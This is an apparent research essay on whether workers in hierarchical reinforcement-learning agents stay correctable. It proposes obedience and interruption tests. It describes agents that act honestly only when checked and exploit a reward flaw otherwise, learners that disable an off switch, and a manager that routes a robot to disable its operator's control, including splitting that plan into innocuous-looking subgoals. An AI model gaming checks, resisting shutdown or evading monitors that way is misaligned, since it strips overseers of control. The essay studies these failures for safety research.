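Vezhnevets and colleagues tested the worker in FeUdal Networks by setting its goals themselves instead of letting the manager choose. They recorded the goals the manager issued while the system played *Seaquest*, then fed the worker one of them as a constant input for a whole episode. They averaged the frames, with everything but the submarine removed, to make a heat map of where the worker had gone. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air. In a 3D task where the agent searches a circular pool for a hidden platform, they held randomly drawn goals for 200 steps each and plotted the different paths the agent took.

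The study rules out a worker that ignored its goals, because such a worker would have produced much the same map every time. But it doesn't show that the worker went where its goals directed. In the two-door room, suppose the goal is (1, 0) for the near door and (0, 1) for the far one, and that training gave steps towards the far door the weights (2, 3) and steps towards the near door the weights (1, 0). Given the far-door goal, the worker heads there with probability 0.95. Given the near-door goal, it still heads for the far door with probability 0.73. The goal changes the worker's behaviour, but the worker usually heads for the far door under either goal.

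For FeUdal Networks, the subgoal reward formula could settle this, since it measures how closely the latent state moved in the goal's direction. An experimenter could use it to score the worker's movement against the held goal, then check whether that score drops when the worker gets a different goal. But the *Seaquest* goals came from the manager's own play, so most of them probably suited the game. Swimming up for air serves the task as well as the goal, so a better test would hold that goal while the submarine had plenty of air and there were points to win lower down. The goals in the pool were random, but not entirely new to the worker, because the manager had occasionally issued random goals in training to encourage exploration.

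In a second study, Vezhnevets and colleagues changed how the worker moves. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. The researchers took a system trained that way, lengthened its goal horizon and the manager's memory by a factor of four, adjusted the discounts, and kept training it without the repeats. It clearly outperformed the same system trained from scratch. Transfer helped on every game, while a similar transfer helped a single-level agent on only one. So the manager's knowledge of where to go seems to survive a change in how the worker gets there. However, both levels started from their earlier weights and kept learning, and the curves show only scores. Freezing the manager and training a new worker on its goals would isolate the manager's contribution, but it still wouldn't show what the worker does with a bad goal.

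### Changing the task behind a subgoal

A more direct test, based on the definition of a bounded worker, keeps the subgoal fixed, changes something that matters only after the subgoal ends, and compares the worker's choices before and after. In the two-door room, suppose the command stays "leave the room" while the goal moves to 3 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one. The whole system's return is now 5 through the near door and −4 through the far one. A worker that maximizes the whole return switches from the far door to the near one, while a worker whose return stops at the door takes the near one both times. The test works only if the change alters which route is best for the whole system. Moving the goal from 10 to 12 steps beyond the near door, for example, would not change either worker's choice.

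The worker also has to be able to observe the change. HAAR's ant, which sees only its own joints and the current skill, passes this test whatever its objective. HIRO's worker is a better subject because it observes the target's location in the navigation tasks. If the change affects only the reward, a frozen worker may be unable to react, so the experimenter has to keep training the worker with the same subgoals and see whether its choices drift, which tests the training signal more than the trained policy.

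FeUdal Networks is an odd case because, in its 3D memory tasks, both the manager and the worker received the latest reward as part of the observation, through a shared perception module. In one task, two objects are in the arms of a T-shaped maze, one worth +1 and the other −1, and the agent has to remember which is which each time it restarts. The worker could pick the better object using its own memory, regardless of the manager's goal.

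A worker that fails the test isn't bounded, but it hasn't necessarily learned to pursue the task's objective. A worker that earns only subgoal rewards also fails if its value estimates bootstrap into the next subgoal. Ordering each worker through the wrong door distinguishes these two kinds of worker.

### Subgoals that lower the return

In the earlier example, a worker that counted the whole return followed a subgoal to use the wrong door only when the bonus for doing so was above 5. With a bonus of 4, such a worker would follow a subgoal that reduced the return by 3 but not one that reduced it by 5. If every test subgoal reduced the return by only 1, the worker would look bounded. The experimenter should therefore test subgoals that reduce the return by a range of amounts, and plot how often the worker follows them against the size of the reduction. The rate stays flat for a bounded worker.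 For a worker with a mixed reward, it falls at some point, and that point is an estimate of how heavily training rewarded following subgoals.

Harmful subgoals may also be harder to reach, so the test should pair each one with a harmless subgoal at the same distance. If the worker reaches 90% of the harmless subgoals and 60% of the harmful ones, the 30-point gap needs an explanation. A worker that reaches 60% of both is just unskilled. When the worker misses a subgoal, the test should also record where it went, because leaving by the better door is evidence of absorption and wandering around the room isn't.

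Random exploration adds noise to all of these measurements. Suppose a worker in a grid takes a random one of four moves 10% of the time. At each step it has a 7.5% chance of departing from its policy's preferred move, so even a perfectly obedient worker would follow a four-step route exactly in only about 73% of runs. Liu and Jing avoided this by measuring frozen policies with random actions switched off inside the options. They kept the manager's 10% of random choices but averaged over them exactly, which removed sampling error from each result. In an obedience test the experimenter would supply the subgoals, so the manager's randomness would also be removed.

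Testing a frozen worker shows what it has learned so far, but not what it would learn next. A worker that follows a harmful subgoal now might stop after further training in which following such subgoals reduced its reward. Repeating the test at several points in training would catch this.

### Familiar goals

If 98 of every 100 subgoals in normal play also serve the task, a worker that pursues only the task will follow about 98 of them. High obedience on the manager's usual subgoals is therefore almost no evidence that the worker is pursuing the subgoals rather than the task. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns a goal that coincided with the intended one in training, then competently pursues it when the two differ. A worker trained under a good manager is at risk of this because the manager's subgoals usually serve the task.

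A policy can also behave well only where someone checks. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a small environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either setting, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing it honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

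Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward, found the policy with the highest return in all 100 training runs. That policy behaves honestly in simulation and exploits in reality. The reward favoured exactly this behaviour, so it isn't goal misgeneralisation, but it causes the same trouble for a tester. The supervisor's check was accurate for the simulation but useless for predicting behaviour in the real task. Developers who keep the hierarchies with the best scores also compare whole policies, so a worker's good behaviour on routine subgoals is only weak evidence of how it will behave on rare ones.

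### Changing or cancelling a subgoal partway

The most important test is to replace or cancel a subgoal while the worker is pursuing it, because correcting a system usually means doing this. It is also when the worker has the most reward at stake. As before, a worker that counts the whole undiscounted return accepts "stop here" at the start of the two-door room only if the bonus for stopping exceeds 3. The bonus needed rises as the worker gets closer to the goal, because the step penalties already incurred no longer count.

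| When the order to stop arrives | Steps left to the goal | Bonus needed, no discounting | Bonus needed, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | above 3 | above 0.10 |
| At the far door | 3 | above 7 | above 5.39 |
| One step from the goal | 1 | above 9 | above 9 |

Discounting makes the worker easy to stop at the start of an episode but has no effect at the last step. A test that cancels subgoals only early in the episode could therefore pass a worker that would ignore a cancellation a few steps later.

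Cutting the worker's return at the end of each subgoal doesn't always help either. Suppose every subgoal, including an order to stop, holds for five steps, and the worker's reward still includes the task reward. At the start, the prize is seven steps away, so it falls outside the worker's return and any positive bonus for obeying is enough. At the far door, the worker can reach the prize in three steps, before its return ends, so carrying on is again worth 7. The incentive to carry on goes away only if the worker's reward excludes the task reward.

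Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, provide a useful way to score such tests, although they studied single language-model agents. Their agents carried out tasks on simulated websites, such as a shop and a map. A user's message 60% of the way through each task added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail. The score, SR(k), is the share of tasks that meet the user's final request within k actions after the message. They compared it with the same agents' scores without the message.

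In tasks with an added requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, met the final request within ten actions about half the time and within thirty actions about 55% of the time. Newer models may do better. In a typical failure, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified the starting point. It may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported the time for the wrong journey.

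These results measure how well agents adapt, but they are weak evidence about resistance. Every message supplied information that the agent needed to succeed, so following it never set the agent back, and no user cancelled a task outright. The results do show how easily a capable agent can carry on with an old instruction through carelessness. A test for resistance would need to compare three kinds of replacement subgoal: one that helps the task, one that makes no difference and one that hurts it. A careless worker misses all three about equally often, whereas one that has absorbed the objective mostly misses the harmful kind.

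One search of preprints found no experiment that measured a worker's resistance to retasking in a jointly trained hierarchy. That is weak evidence that none exists, but the papers on the hierarchies discussed so far don't report one either.

### When an interruption changes what a learner does

An operator can also interrupt a worker without its cooperation by overriding its actions. A manager can do the same to its own options, interrupting whenever choosing again has a higher value than continuing. Option-critic uses the same comparison to update its terminations. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting this way never lowers the return from any state, and raises it wherever there is some chance of such an interruption.

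In one example, an agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which moves it straight to a landmark. Following each controller to its landmark takes 600 steps. Switching to the next controller as soon as that looks better cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. In another example, a mass must move from position 0 to position 2, using one controller that stops it at 1 and another that stops it at 2. Interrupting the first controller avoids the stop at 1 and cuts the time from more than 200 steps to 121. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the theorem to the average reward per step.

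The options in these examples were fixed, so they could not learn to avoid interruption. The theorem also covers only interruptions that the manager estimates will raise the return, whereas an operator who stops a robot for safety usually lowers it. If the worker keeps learning, these safety stops could affect its value estimates.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example of the harm that learning from interruptions can do. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it in. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from the interruptions stays indoors, although the designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A robot that could prevent the shutdown would have a reason to do so instead.

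Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property in small, fully explorable environments. Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best next action, whichever action the agent takes, so overriding that action doesn't change the estimates. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates for the states where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. The proofs also require the agent to keep exploring, so the operator can't interrupt with certainty from the start, although the probability of interruption can rise towards 1.

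Langlois and Everitt tested four learners in two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can pick up whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. The table shows what the trained agents were most likely to do at their first opportunity.

| Learner | What its update uses after an interruption | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
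|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, repaired | An action from the agent's own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, ordinary | The action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of the whole policy | Yes | No |

The learners that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, in both cases because they ignore anything that changes their actions after they have chosen them. The repaired Sarsa was also less steady than the table suggests. Individual runs switched between strategies late in training, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed.

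By analogy, these results favour the update that continues under the old subgoal for a worker. Like the repaired Sarsa, it leaves the replacement out of the estimate. Continuing under the new subgoal is closer to ordinary Sarsa, because the value then includes the operator's effect on the worker's future. The proofs don't cover neural networks or a manager that keeps changing.

Many workers use neither kind of update. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. FeUdal Networks trains its worker on returns the system actually collected, so an interruption that lowers the return would probably make the worker less likely to repeat the actions that led to it. The same is probably true of language-model workers that learn from the final answer.

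When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what the others learn. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that can't tell when another agent has been interrupted gets different rewards for the same action. The paper proposes signaling every agent when an interruption happens and dropping those steps from learning. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted experience can itself introduce bias, so the remedy may not work outside the conditions assumed in its proof.

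### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment, which nobody appears to have run, uses a grid of rooms small enough to solve exactly and varies two things while the manager and worker train together.

The test varies the worker's reward and whether its value estimate stops at the end of a subgoal or continues into the next one. The reward is (1 − w) times the task reward plus w times a subgoal reward, which is 1 for completing the manager's subgoal. The weight w ranges from 0, where the worker receives only task reward, to 1, where it receives only subgoal reward. The worker sees its position, its subgoal and the location of the goal, so it has the information to head for the goal and ignore its subgoal.

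The worker should be a small neural network, because a lookup table would have no learned values for subgoals absent from training. Half of the training runs would include orders to stop, to distinguish workers that follow only the orders they were trained on from workers that also follow new ones.

After training, the experimenter freezes the worker, switches off its random actions and replaces the manager's subgoals with test subgoals. The grid is small enough to calculate exactly how much return is lost by following each subgoal from each position. The experimenter plots how often the worker follows subgoals that lower the return against the size of the loss, and compares this with how often it follows harmless subgoals at the same distance.

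A worker whose objective includes the full undiscounted return follows a subgoal when w/(1 − w) exceeds the return it would lose by doing so, so the weights should not be evenly spaced. The table gives the predictions for three subgoals from the two-door room.

| Subgoal weight w | w/(1 − w) | Stop at the start (loses 3) | Use the wrong door (loses 5) | Stop at the far door (loses 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
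| 0.5 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.8 | 4 | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| 0.95 | 19 | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

Nearly all the change happens between weights of 0.75 and 0.9, so an experiment with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 would miss it. The most interesting condition is w = 1, where the worker never receives task reward. If its value estimate stops at the end of each subgoal, it should follow every subgoal it can carry out. If the estimate continues into later subgoals, it should still use the wrong door when told to, but it may ignore an order to stop, since it receives no more subgoals after stopping.

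If trained workers obeyed far more than the table predicts, joint training would be less dangerous than the incentives suggest, perhaps because early training under a clumsy manager teaches a lasting habit of following orders. If workers at w = 1 with a cut-off estimate refused harmful orders, something other than reward or value estimates would have to be causing the refusals. The obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment with shared and separate weights. We can't infer much about language models from a grid like this, because they can guess the purpose of an order from its wording.

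### Bounded workers in an unbounded system

Even if every worker passed all of these tests, the whole system could still resist correction, because the manager is an ordinary reinforcement learner whose actions are subgoals.

Vezhnevets and colleagues make this precise in their derivation of the manager's update. Suppose each sub-policy runs for c steps and ends in some state with a known probability. Combining the manager's choice with that probability gives

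π^TP(s_{t+c} | s_t) = p(s_{t+c} | s_t, μ(s_t))

where μ is the manager's policy and p is the chance of ending in each state after following the chosen sub-policy. They call π^TP a transition policy. It selects the state c steps ahead in the way that a normal policy selects an action, and the original task becomes an equivalent one with fewer, longer steps. The standard theorem for improving a policy by its return therefore applies to it. So does everything else about agents that maximise return, including their reasons to avoid being switched off.

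For example, suppose that an operator watches the far door of the two-door room and stops the robot there half the time. Going by the far door then gives an average return of −4 + 0.5 × 7 = −0.5. Going first to a switch that disables the operator's control takes two extra steps but raises the return to −2 − 4 + 7 = 1. A manager that maximises return sends the robot to the switch, then to the far door, then to the goal. The worker can do this by completing three short subgoals, without any preference about the goal or the operator.

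Q-learning ignores interruptions only if the operator's override counts as a change to the learner's own action, so a manager trained with it can still have this problem. When an operator stops the worker, the manager's record shows that it ordered "go to the goal" and the robot stayed at the door. Q-learning treats this as how the environment behaves and values the detour accordingly. Langlois and Everitt point out that whether a learner accounts for an intervention can depend on how the designer records it. If the designer instead logged the interrupted stretch as though the manager had ordered "stay here", the value of "go to the goal" would come only from uninterrupted runs. The manager would then value the direct route at 3 and leave the switch alone.

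HAC's hindsight actions already do something similar, but its penalty for failed subgoal tests would have the opposite effect if an interruption happened during a test.

Bounded workers still have practical value. An operator who takes over from the manager can redirect the system, which isn't true of option-critic. If the manager fails or someone disconnects it, the workers don't carry on with its plan. A manager also has to order the workers to disable the off switch, and if subgoals are readable, a person or a program can monitor for that order. If subgoals are in a learned latent space, the monitor would first have to work out what they mean.

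The objection is that a worker trained only to reach its subgoals may not refuse harmful ones. It would disable the switch as readily as it opens a door, and a more capable worker could carry out a wider range of harmful orders. Giving the worker the task's objective wouldn't fix this. It would then refuse subgoals that lower the return, but disabling the switch raises the return, so it would comply and might even disable the switch without being told.

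Refusal of a subgoal has to come from something other than the task reward, such as a fixed list of permitted subgoals or an overseer whose approval doesn't depend on results, as in MONA. Either could block "disable the switch" but would not easily catch the same plan issued as "go to the panel", "open the cover" and "lower the lever", since each could be part of ordinary maintenance. The checker would have to look at the whole sequence, which requires a horizon at least as long as the manager's.
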